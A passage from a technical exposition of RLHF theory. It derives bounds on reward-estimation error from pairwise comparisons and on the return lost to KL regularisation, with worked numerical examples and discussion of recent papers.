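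Counting a non-negative term twice leaves an upper bound valid but looser. It does more harm when someone uses the terms to decide what to fix, because the repeated cause looks more important than it is. Mixing terms from different splits can also leave a term out, and then the bound may be false. In the example, adding the regularised gap of 0.158 to the regularisation error of 0.030 gives 0.188, which is less than the true gap of 0.232. The missing 0.044 is the difference between the KL penalties of the penalised optimum and the learned policy.

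## Bounding the error of a reward estimated from comparisons

Error in the estimated reward affects the sub-optimality gap through differences between true and estimated returns. The size of these differences depends on how many comparisons people made, which trajectories they compared and how evenly matched those trajectories were. Maximum-likelihood theory bounds the differences in terms of these factors, first for rewards linear in known features and then for general reward classes.

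### From answers to an estimate

Let $r_\theta(s,a)=\theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, where $\phi(s,a)$ lists $d$ known features and $\theta$ holds the unknown coefficients. For comparison $i$, let $x_i$ be the summed features of the first trajectory minus those of the second, so that $\theta\cdot x_i$ is the difference in return. Let $y_i=1$ if the person prefers the first trajectory and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average negative log-likelihood is

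$$\ell(\theta)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[y_i\log\sigma(\theta\cdot x_i)+(1-y_i)\log\sigma(-\theta\cdot x_i)\Big].$$

The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ minimises $\ell$ over all coefficient vectors of length at most $B$. In the running example, each of the six state-action pairs can have its own feature, so that $\theta$ is the list of six rewards. Suppose people compare each of three pairs of trajectories 40 times.

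| First trajectory | Second trajectory | First preferred | Estimated difference | True difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, better in A | L, worse in A | 22 of 40 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| R, better in B | R, worse in B | 23 of 40 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| L, better in A | R, better in B | 19 of 40 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

Three free differences can match three frequencies exactly, so each estimate is the log-odds of the recorded answers, for instance $\log(22/18)\approx0.2$. These log-odds equal the return differences implied by the learner's estimates in the example, so ordinary chance variation in 120 answers is enough to make the learner go right.

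Many other rewards also fit the data. The true rewards have a total log-likelihood only 0.9 below the maximum, and equal rewards for all four trajectories have one 0.7 below it. The usual large-sample 95% confidence set for three unknowns includes both, because it contains all rewards whose log-likelihood is within 3.9 of the maximum.

### The maximum-likelihood bound

Define $\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$ and $\|v\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma v}$. For the error $\Delta=\hat\theta-\theta^*$, where $\theta^*$ is the true coefficient vector,

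$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\Delta\cdot x_i)^2}.$$

This norm is the root-mean-square error of the estimated return differences over the pairs that people compared. In the table, the errors are −0.1, 0.1 and −0.4, so the norm is 0.245.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{\kappa^2\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}+\lambda B^2}$$

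for any $\lambda>0$ and a universal constant $C$. The $\lambda$ term handles directions that no comparison touches. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, $\lambda$ can be zero, and the error is of order $\kappa\sqrt{d/n}$. The link constant $\kappa$ is one over the smallest slope of $\sigma$ on the range of return differences that the reward class allows.

Two formulas in the paper need correcting. The smallest slope quoted earlier has $LB$ in its exponents, but it should have $2LB$, as in the proof, because the difference of two feature vectors of length $L$ can have length $2L$. The lemma for trajectories gives the smallest slope as $1/(2+e^{-2HLB})$, which cannot be right because it exceeds 1/4, the maximum slope of $\sigma$. The denominator is missing the term $e^{2HLB}$, which appears in the proof and is the only source of the exponential dependence on the horizon.

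### The proof in outline

The first step bounds the curvature of the loss from below. The matrix of second derivatives is $\frac1n\sum_i\sigma'(\theta\cdot x_i)\,x_ix_i^\top$, and every slope in it is at least $1/\kappa$. The loss therefore rises at least quadratically around the truth:

$$\ell(\hat\theta)-\ell(\theta^*)-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\kappa}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2.$$

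The second step bounds the noise. With unlimited data the gradient at $\theta^*$ would be zero. With $n$ answers it is

$$\nabla\ell(\theta^*)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(y_i-\sigma(\theta^*\cdot x_i)\big)x_i.$$

Each bracket has mean zero and variance at most 1/4. Measured in the norm of $\Sigma^{-1}$, the squared gradient is on average at most

$$\frac{1}{4n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_i=\frac{d}{4n},$$

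because the sum equals $n$ times the trace of the $d\times d$ identity matrix. A concentration inequality for quadratic forms turns this average into a high-probability bound of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$.

The third step joins the two. Since $\hat\theta$ minimises the loss, $\ell(\hat\theta)\le\ell(\theta^*)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\frac{1}{2\kappa}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\le-\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\cdot\Delta\le\|\nabla\ell(\theta^*)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma,$$

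and dividing by $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma$ leaves an error of at most $2\kappa$ times the gradient noise. If $\Sigma$ is not invertible, the same argument works with $\Sigma+\lambda I$. The extra term stays small because two vectors of length at most $B$ are at most $2B$ apart.

This bound is loose by a factor of about $\sqrt\kappa$ because the argument combines the flattest possible curve with the noisiest possible answers. The two cannot occur together, because the variance of an answer equals $\sigma'$ at the true difference, so answers are nearly certain where the curve is flat. In large samples, the covariance of $\hat\theta$ approaches $1/n$ times the inverse of the second-derivative matrix. The mean squared error is then at most $\kappa d/n$, so the error is at most $\sqrt{\kappa d/n}$.

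Guoxi Chen, Xing Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, work out the constant. For linear rewards and invertible $\Sigma$ their bound is

$$\|\Delta\|_\Sigma\le\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d+2\sqrt{d\log(2/\delta)}+2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

In the running example, returns lie between 0 and 2, which gives $\kappa\approx9.5$. With $d=3$, $n=120$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 3.6, which is useless because the error cannot exceed 2.8 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. By this formula, guaranteeing an error of 0.1 takes about 150,000 comparisons, whereas by the large-sample calculation, about 1,200 bring the typical error down to 0.1.

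### What the norm leaves uncontrolled

The norm averages over the compared pairs, so the error on a rare pair can be much larger than the norm. If a pair makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, its error can reach $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma/\sqrt p$. Each pair in the table has $p=1/3$, so its error can reach 0.42. The first decision depends on the comparison between A and B, whose error of 0.4 is close to this maximum.

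Pairs that nobody compared can be worse. For any difference $v$ between the features of two trajectories, or between the average features of two policies,

$$|v\cdot\Delta|\le\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}\,\|\Delta\|_\Sigma.$$

The first factor measures how well the data cover that difference. Nobody in the example compared the worse route through A with the worse route through B, so the learner has to infer the difference by chaining all three comparisons. This gives $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}=3$ and a possible error of 0.73, although the actual error is 0.2 because part of it cancels. If people had made only the two comparisons within A and within B, the first factor would be infinite for any difference between A and B. The second factor could then be zero while the learner's first choice was arbitrary. Maximising the plain estimate can therefore fail however large $n$ is. The section on missing data explains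 how pessimism addresses this problem.

### Confidence sets for general reward classes

The curvature argument fails for neural networks because they are not linear in their parameters. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound with an extra term that is proportional to the reward's largest second derivative and does not shrink as $n$ grows. Guoxi Chen and colleagues remove this term, provided that $n$ is large enough, that $B$ is below a certain limit, and that the compared pairs vary in every direction of the reward's gradient at the true parameters. Standard networks easily violate the last condition. For instance, a constant added to the network's output cancels from every comparison, so the compared pairs do not vary in its direction.

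Zhan and colleagues avoid parameters altogether. They fix a class $\mathcal G$ of candidate reward functions that contains the true one and keep every candidate that explains the answers almost as well as the best:

$$\mathcal R=\Big\{r\in\mathcal G:\ \sum_{i=1}^n\log P_r(y_i)\ \ge\ \max_{r'\in\mathcal G}\sum_{i=1}^n\log P_{r'}(y_i)-\zeta\Big\}.$$

Here $P_r(y_i)$ is the probability of the recorded answer $y_i$ under reward $r$. The slack $\zeta$ must be large enough that the set contains the true reward $r^*$.

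For a fixed candidate $r$, the likelihood ratio $\prod_iP_r(y_i)/P_{r^*}(y_i)$ has expected value 1 when the answers come from $r^*$. By Markov's inequality, the log-likelihood of $r$ therefore exceeds that of $r^*$ by more than $\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at most $\delta$. For a finite class, applying this to each candidate with failure probability $\delta/|\mathcal G|$ gives a slack of $\zeta=\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)$, which is about 16.8 for a million candidates and $\delta=0.05$.

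For an infinite class, the bracketing number replaces the number of candidates. An $\varepsilon$-bracket is a pair of functions, one below the other, whose gaps sum to at most $\varepsilon$ over the two possible answers to any comparison. The bracketing number $\mathcal N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of $\varepsilon$-brackets such that every candidate's preference probabilities lie inside one of them. With $\varepsilon=1/n$, the upper function of a bracket sums to at most $1+1/n$ over the two answers. Its likelihood ratio therefore has expected value at most $(1+1/n)^n<e$, and the argument for finite classes still holds with $\zeta$ of order $\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)$. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N(1/n)$ is of order $d\log n$ when the bounds on features and coefficients are fixed.

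A second lemma shows that every candidate in the set predicts preferences well. The mean squared error of its predicted probabilities, over new pairs drawn like the data, is at most a constant times $\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)/n$. There is no $\kappa$ in this statement. It appears only in the last step, which converts probabilities into returns. An error in a return difference is at most $\kappa$ times the error in the probability, so

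$$\mathbb E\Big[\big|(r(\tau^1)-r(\tau^0))-(r^*(\tau^1)-r^*(\tau^0))\big|^2\Big]\le\frac{c\,\kappa^2\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)}{n}.$$

For linear rewards, this matches the earlier bound up to logarithmic factors. For a large neural network, the bracketing number is hard to compute and may be very large, so the theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't give a usable number. The set may not contain the true reward if the class leaves it out or if people do not follow the assumed preference model.

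### What comparisons reveal about single steps

The running example has six unknown rewards, but trajectory comparisons determine only three numbers, because constant shifts and potential shaping account for the other three degrees of freedom. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) accordingly takes return differences as the learning target, with people comparing each new trajectory to one from a fixed reference policy.

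Comparisons therefore cannot always determine the reward for a single step, which matters if someone later reuses the estimated reward in a changed environment. Suppose the learner assigns L a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, and the two actions in A rewards of 1.0 and 0.7 instead of 0.5 and 0.2. Every return stays the same. If the environment then changed so that L led to B, the best return from L would be 0.9 under the true rewards, compared with 0.7 from R. Under the estimated rewards, the best return from L would be only 0.4, so the learner would wrongly choose R.

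Random transitions can show where some of this credit belongs. If L sometimes led to B, people could compare two trajectories that both pass through B and differ only in the first action. Their answers would reveal the difference in immediate reward between L and R. The rewards would then be known up to a constant per step, which doesn't affect any decision. But if L rarely led to B, the data would contain few of these pairs, and the estimate of that difference would be poor.

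When people compare two actions in the same state, each answer concerns a single step. If they judge by $Q^*$, the same maximum-likelihood bound applies with $x_i=\phi(s,a^1)-\phi(s,a^0)$. It limits the error in advantage differences, not in immediate rewards, because the labeller's judgement already includes the rewards from later steps.

In a deterministic problem, trajectory comparisons and action comparisons contain the same information about returns. The advantages in the example are 0 for L, −0.3 for R, 0 for both better actions, −0.3 for the worse action in A and −0.2 for the worse action in B. Adding them along any trajectory gives its return minus 1.0, so the advantages are themselves a reward that fits every trajectory comparison. They differ from the true reward by potential shaping, with the optimal values as the potential. In practice, action comparisons require the person to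 look ahead, while trajectory comparisons leave that to the planning algorithm.

### The link constant in numbers

For the logistic curve and a largest return difference of $z$, the link constant is $\kappa=e^z+2+e^{-z}$. The last two columns below show how many comparisons are needed for the same accuracy, relative to the number needed for a range of 1.

| Largest difference | Smallest slope | $\kappa$ | Comparisons by the maximum-likelihood bound ($\kappa^2$) | Comparisons by the large-sample calculation ($\kappa$) |
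|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 875 | 30 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 19 million | 4,300 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 490 million | $9\times10^{15}$ | 95 million |

This happens because a lopsided comparison almost always has the same outcome. When the rewards of two trajectories differ by 10, a person picks the worse one about once in 22,000 tries. A few answers show which trajectory is better, but not whether the difference is 8 or 12. Estimating the difference requires enough comparisons to count the rare mistakes.

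The size matters when the learner has to rank two good options and people have compared each only with a bad one. Suppose the good options' rewards exceed the bad option's by 10 and 11. The learner needs about 300,000 comparisons of each good option with the bad one to separate the two good options by two standard errors. If people compare the two good options directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, and about 15 comparisons are enough.

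Long horizons make the bound worse because a return is the sum of the rewards at each step. With rewards between 0 and 1, the returns of two $H$-step trajectories can differ by as much as $H$, so $\kappa$ grows like $e^H$, as Zhan and colleagues point out. Typical differences are much smaller. If rewards were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the returns of two 100-step trajectories would usually differ by about 4, but the worst-case bound would be calculated with a difference of 100.

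Dividing all returns by $H$ would keep the differences at most 1, but it would also assume that people pick the best possible trajectory over the worst only 73% of the time. If people are that noisy, the exponential factor disappears, but converting the learner's errors back to the original scale multiplies the number of comparisons needed by $H^2$.

Action comparisons can also avoid an automatic factor of $e^H$. Zhan and colleagues note that advantages can stay small even when returns grow with $H$, since one bad action may reduce the return only slightly if the agent acts well afterwards. Their bound for action comparisons uses the smallest slope over the range of advantages. It requires, among other things, that labellers judge by $Q^*$ and that few states have a second action almost as good as the best.

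### Weakening the exponential factor

Recent methods let the learner choose what people compare. In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Mingyu Chen, Yiding Chen and colleagues (2025) study a language model that collects new comparisons during training. Earlier methods often drew one response from the current policy and the other from the initial one. As the policy improves, people prefer its response in nearly every comparison, so their choices become uninformative.

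Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works in about $R_{\max}$ rounds, where $R_{\max}$ is the range of the reward. In each round, one response comes from the policy in training and the other from a fixed opponent, and the resulting policy becomes the next opponent. The proof rests on an inequality for the best response $y^*$, the policy's response $y$ and the opponent's response $y'$. If $y$ is at most 1 better than $y'$, then

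$$r(y^*)-r(y)\le20R_{\max}\big[\Pr(y^*\succ y')-\Pr(y\succ y')\big].$$

An error in preference probabilities then grows by only a factor of $R_{\max}$ when converted to an error in reward. If the opponent is much worse than the best response, each round improves on the opponent by at least a constant amount, so about $R_{\max}$ rounds suffice.

The resulting sample size for a gap of $\varepsilon$ is of order $dR_{\max}^7/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. This is polynomial in $R_{\max}$ but can still be large. At $R_{\max}=10$, $R_{\max}^7$ is 10 million, compared with 490 million for $\kappa^2$, although the constants could reverse this comparison. The theorem assumes that the reward class contains the true reward, that preference probabilities are linear in known features (an appendix relaxes this), and that the optimal policy is not too far from the reference policy. It covers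 only one-step problems, and Mingyu Chen and colleagues leave token-level MDPs to future work.

Their experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model agree with the theory only loosely. On held-out prompts, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3%, compared with 72.4% for repeated DPO and 73.0% for an earlier exploration method. In a separate test, the win rate over the initial model after three iterations was 91.2% when both responses came from the current policy and 89.4% when one came from the initial model. Neither experiment varied the reward range, so neither tests the predicted scaling with that range.

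Another line of work replaces the smallest slope with the slope near the truth. The logistic curve is self-concordant, meaning that its slopes at two points differ by at most a factor of $e^{|z_1-z_2|}$. *Learning What to Recommend* (2026) uses this inequality for one-step problems. Once every remaining candidate is within 1 of the truth, the slope at each candidate is within a factor of $e \approx 2.7$ of the slope at the truth, however flat the curve is. The proof can then match the curvature to the actual noise.

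The learner first has to get that close. *Enjoying Non-linearity in Multinomial Logistic Bandits* (2025) does this with an exploration phase whose length is proportional to $\kappa$, after which no exponential constant appears. The length also includes a factor of $336^2$, or about 113,000. At $\kappa=22{,}000$, these two factors multiply to about 2.5 billion rounds, before counting the others.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) extend the local approach to general reward classes in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*. Their algorithm picks both options together, favouring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain difference. As it learns, both options approach the best one, so their reward difference nears zero, where the curve is steepest. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds has a main term of order $\sqrt T$ that does not contain $\kappa$, plus $\kappa$ times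 a lower-order term. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as directly observed rewards. This holds in the long run. If all other factors were 1, the $\kappa$ term would dominate until $T$ reached $\kappa^2$, about 490 million rounds for a reward difference of 10.

The results are weaker for sequential problems. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers online learning from trajectory comparisons, and its bound on the total shortfall still contains a factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. It also discusses an earlier bound without $\kappa$, but that bound assumes that preference probabilities are linear, which rules out the flat tails that cause the difficulty.

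None of these methods can make up for a fixed dataset in which every comparison is lopsided. An answer about a pair with true difference $z$ carries Fisher information $\sigma'(z)$ about that difference, so no unbiased estimate from $n$ such answers can have a variance below $1/(n\sigma'(z))$. At $z=10$, a standard error of 0.1 requires at least 2.2 million answers about that pair.

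## Bounding the cost of the KL penalty

The regularisation error, $J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)$, is the return a learner loses by maximising the penalised objective, even if it knows every reward and transition exactly. Its size depends on how the penalised optimal policy, $\pi^*_\beta$, chooses actions.

### The soft Bellman equations

In a state at the last step, let $q(a)$ be the reward of action $a$. The learner chooses a distribution $p$ over actions to maximise $\sum_a p(a)q(a)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Define

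$$v=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta},\qquad p^*(a)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{(q(a)-v)/\beta}.$$

The probabilities $p^*(a)$ sum to one by the choice of $v$. Taking logarithms gives $q(a)=v+\beta\log\frac{p^*(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}$, and putting this into the objective turns it into

$$v-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*).$$

The divergence is zero when $p=p^*$ and positive otherwise, so $p^*$ is the only maximiser and attains the value $v$. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, bases a training method for language-model agents on this identity.

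At earlier steps, $q(a)$ also includes the value of the next state. An action affects the future only through the state it leads to, so the same calculation works backwards from the last step. With $V^*_{\beta,H+1}=0$, the soft Bellman equations are

$$Q^*_{\beta,h}(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[V^*_{\beta,h+1}(s')\big],$$

$$V^*_{\beta,h}(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*_{\beta,h}(s,a)/\beta},$$

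and the optimal penalised policy is

$$\pi^*_{\beta,h}(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q^*_{\beta,h}(s,a)-V^*_{\beta,h}(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

The difference in the exponent is the action's advantage under the penalised objective. The value $V^*_{\beta,h}$ is a "soft" maximum of the Q-values. It approaches their average under the reference policy as $\beta$ grows, and the largest Q-value as $\beta$ falls to zero, provided the reference policy sometimes takes the best action.

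The soft maximum applies only to actions, and the equations take an ordinary average over next states. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* contrasts them with a recursion that uses $\beta\log\mathbb E[e^{V(s')/\beta}]$ for next states too, which treats random transitions as if the agent could choose them. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a state worth 0. Its average value is 0.01, but at $\beta=0.1$ the second recursion gives 0.54.

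Applying the one-state identity at every step gives an exact formula for the regularised gap of any policy:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi^*_{\beta,h}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) states this result for finite horizons. In *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, Liu (2026) proves the discounted version, in which the gap is $\beta$ times the divergence between two distributions of whole trajectories. For the penalised learner in the running example, the first decision contributes 0.155 of the regularised gap of 0.158, and the second contributes 0.003.

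### The linear bound

The standard bound on the regularisation error takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi^*)-\beta K(\pi^*)&=J_\beta(\pi^*)&&\text{by definition}\\&\le J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)&&\text{because }\pi^*_\beta\text{ maximises }J_\beta\\&\le J(\pi^*_\beta)&&\text{because the penalty is never negative.}\end{aligned}$$

Rearranging gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\le\beta K(\pi^*)=\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\big].$$

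If there are several optimal policies, the bound holds for each, so one can use the optimal policy closest to the reference. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, describe the bound as well known and note that its proof does not use the structure of the reward or the penalty.

For a deterministic optimal policy, the divergence in a state is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference policy takes the optimal action. With a uniform reference policy over $|A|$ actions, the bound is therefore $\beta H\log|A|$, which grows in proportion to the horizon. Some of this growth reflects a real increase in loss, because the total loss over $H$ unrelated copies of the same decision is $H$ times the loss on one copy.

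The bound can easily exceed the largest possible loss. Suppose a language model's best answer has 500 tokens and the reference model gives each of them probability 0.5. Then $K(\pi^*)=500\log2\approx347$, and at $\beta=0.1$ the bound is about 35. If the reward for a whole answer lies between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 1, so the bound is useless.

The bound is infinite if the reference policy never takes an action that the optimal policy takes. The penalised optimum is the reference policy times an exponential, so it never takes that action either, however small $\beta$ is. If the reference policy in the running example never went left, the penalised optimum would earn at most 0.7 for every $\beta$.

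With continuous actions, this can happen even if the reference policy spreads its choices everywhere. *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with one state, actions between 0 and 1 and a uniform reference policy. The reward is 1 at exactly $1/2$ and 0 everywhere else. The penalised optimal policy chooses $1/2$ with probability zero, so it earns 0 at every temperature. The paper also proves a general result: as $\beta$ falls to zero, the penalised values converge to the best values attainable after ignoring any set of actions with probability zero under the reference policy.

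An infinite bound does not always mean a large loss, however. The three-line proof also works with any other policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$, which gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\le\big[J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\big]+\beta K(\pi).$$

Suppose the reward in the one-state example were $1-|a-\tfrac12|$, so that actions near the best one are nearly as good. The policy that always chooses $1/2$ has infinite divergence. A policy that chooses uniformly between 0.3 and 0.7 loses 0.1 on average and has a divergence of $\log 2.5$. At $\beta=0.1$, this gives a bound of 0.19 on the loss, which is actually about 0.10.

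### How loose the linear bound is

Consider one decision between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.5, with a uniform reference policy. The penalised optimum takes the worse action with probability $1/(1+e^{0.5/\beta})$, so it loses $0.5/(1+e^{0.5/\beta})$ in expected reward. The linear bound on this loss is $\beta\log2$. The table compares the loss with the bound for this decision and for the running example.

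| $\beta$ | One decision: loss | One decision: bound | Running example: loss | Running example: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.134 | 0.347 | 0.208 | 0.693 |
| 0.2 | 0.038 | 0.139 | 0.114 | 0.277 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.069 | 0.030 | 0.139 |
| 0.05 | 0.00002 | 0.035 | 0.0015 | 0.069 |
| 0.02 | $7\times10^{-12}$ | 0.014 | $2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.028 |

At $\beta=0.1$, the bound is about 21 times the loss for the single decision and nearly 5 times the loss in the running example. Halving $\beta$ halves the bound but reduces the loss by a much larger factor.

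The bound is much tighter when the difference between the actions is close to $\beta$. For two actions that differ by $\Delta$, the loss is $\Delta/(1+e^{\Delta/\beta})$. This is largest when $\Delta\approx1.28\beta$, where it equals $0.28\beta$, compared with a bound of $0.69\beta$. So in this case, a bound that doesn't depend on $\Delta$ can be tighter than the linear one by at most a factor of 2.5.

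The loss can also grow with $\log|A|$, as the bound does. Suppose one action out of 1,000 is better than all the others by 0.69, the reference policy is uniform and $\beta=0.1$. The KL-regularized policy still gives the 999 worse actions half the probability in total, so the loss is 0.35 and the bound is 0.69.

### The exponential bound

Müller and Cayci prove that the regularisation error in a finite discounted MDP falls exponentially in $1/\beta$. They assume that the reference policy gives every action positive probability. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which any suboptimal action falls short of the best action in its state, measured by $Q^*$, and let $c$ be the total discounted divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy. Their returns are multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Without that factor, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the bound for $\beta\le1$ is

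$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^*_\beta)\le2H^2\,\beta^{-c}\,e^{-\Delta(1/\beta-1)},\qquad H=\frac1{1-\gamma}.$$

The paper computes $c$ for the given distribution of starting states. The proof needs a bound on the value in every state, so it is safer to use the largest $c$ over all starting states.

The proof follows the penalised optimum as the penalty weakens. Let $t=1/\beta$ and let $\pi_t$ be the penalised optimum at that temperature. By the soft Bellman equations,

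$$\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)+t\,Q^*_\beta(s,a)-t\,V^*_\beta(s).$$

The quantity $tV^*_\beta(s)$ is the maximum over policies of $t$ times the ordinary value minus the expected divergence. When $t$ changes slightly, the maximum changes at the same rate as if the maximising policy stayed fixed, so its derivative is the ordinary value $V^{\pi_t}(s)$. The same argument applies to $tQ^*_\beta(s,a)$, which gives

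$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)-V^{\pi_t}(s)=\mathrm{Adv}^{\pi_t}(s,a).$$

Müller and Cayci derive this equation geometrically. They show that the penalised optima lie on a path that starts at the reference policy and follows the steepest ascent of the unpenalised return, under a particular measure of distance between policies.

By the linear bound, $\pi_t$ is within $c/t$ of the optimal value in every state, so its advantages exceed the optimal advantages by at most $c/t$. The log-probability of a suboptimal action therefore changes at a rate of at most $-\Delta+c/t$. Integrating from 1 to $t$ shows that the action's probability is at most $e^{-\Delta(t-1)+c\log t}$. The lost return is the sum, over suboptimal actions, of how often the policy takes each action times the return lost each time. Bounding both factors completes the proof.

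Integrating the corresponding lower limit on the advantages shows that the loss is at least a constant times $\beta^{\gamma c}e^{-\Delta/\beta}$, so the two bounds match up to a power of $\beta$. The constant in the lower bound contains the smallest probability with which the penalised optimum visits any state, so the bounds match only if this probability does not tend to zero as $\beta$ falls.

In the running example it does vanish. The smallest action gap is 0.2, in state B, but the penalised optimum reaches B only by first choosing R, which costs 0.3. The loss accordingly falls like $e^{-0.3/\beta}$ and not like $e^{-0.2/\beta}$. (The example has a finite horizon, but the argument carries over.)

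The exponential theorem explains why the losses in the table fall so fast, but at ordinary temperatures its bound is rarely tighter than the linear one. The factor $\beta^{-c}$ can be enormous because $c$ grows with the horizon. For example, with $\gamma=0.9$, two actions per state, a uniform reference policy and $\Delta=0.5$, we have $H=10$ and $c\approx6.9$. At $\beta=0.1$, the exponential bound is about 19 million and the linear bound is 0.69. The exponential bound is smaller only when $\beta$ is below about 0.013.

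Small action gaps make the comparison worse for the exponential bound. With $\Delta=0.05$, $\beta$ would have to be below about 0.0008. A single near-tie sets the exponent for the whole bound, even though choosing the slightly worse of two nearly equal actions lowers the value very little. The linear bound is therefore more useful when the gaps are unknown or small compared with $\beta$. If all the gaps are known and the problem is small, one can compute the loss exactly by solving the soft Bellman equations.

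### Ridge terms and visitation penalties

Unlike the ridge term $\lambda$ in the estimation bounds, the KL penalty acts on the choice of policy, so the sub-optimality it causes remains even with more data. The ridge term concerns the estimation of the reward coefficients. The learner may add $\lambda\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss it minimises, or $\lambda$ may appear only in the norm that measures the coefficients' error. With more data, $\lambda$ can shrink like $1/n$, and its effect disappears. Nika and colleagues use separate notation for the two, although both appear in their bound for DPO.

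The two can still interact, because shrinking the estimated rewards acts like raising $\beta$. If a ridge term shrank every estimated reward in the running example to half its true value, a learner using $\beta=0.1$ would learn the penalised optimum for $\beta=0.2$. Its loss would be 0.114 instead of 0.030.

The penalty can also measure distance in different ways. The one used here averages the divergence between action probabilities over the states visited, and Müller and Cayci call its discounted form the Kakade divergence. The MDP extension by Nika and colleagues compares visitation distributions instead. At any step $h$, the two are related by

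$$\mathrm{KL}(d_h^\pi\,\|\,d_h^{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathrm{KL}(\text{state distributions})+\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref},h}(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\big].$$

Suppose that at the first of 100 steps, the reference policy takes some action 1% of the time and the learned policy always takes it. The action leads to a region that neither policy can leave, where both behave identically. The per-state divergence is $\log100\approx4.6$ at the first step and zero afterwards. The visitation divergence is 4.6 at each of the 100 steps, or about 460 in total, because the learned policy stays in a region that the reference policy reaches only 1% of the time.

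Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalising differences in visitation because small changes in actions can lead to very different states. They use the $\chi^2$ divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily than KL does. In their tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose control and RLHF, penalties on visitation led to a higher true reward than penalties on action probabilities.

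The three-line proof also covers such penalties, with the new divergence in place of $K$. The soft Bellman equations don't apply to them, because a visitation penalty in one state depends on how often the policy reaches that state from other states. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, study long-run average rewards and show that the per-state form of the penalty leads to a dual problem that closely resembles the Bellman optimality equations. Values of $\beta$ are not directly comparable between papers that use different kinds of penalty.

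### Which optimum is the right benchmark?

Researchers disagree about whether to compare a learned policy with the true optimum $\pi^*$ or with the penalised optimum $\pi^*_\beta$. The regularisation error counts as a loss only in the comparison with $\pi^*$.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) compare policies by true reward alone, without the KL penalty. They treat the penalty as a tool against overoptimisation, in which a policy exploits errors in the estimated reward and its true quality falls. They argue that KL is too weak for this purpose and propose a $\chi^2$ penalty instead. If the penalty is only a tool, and possibly a poor one, it makes little sense to count it when judging how good a policy is.

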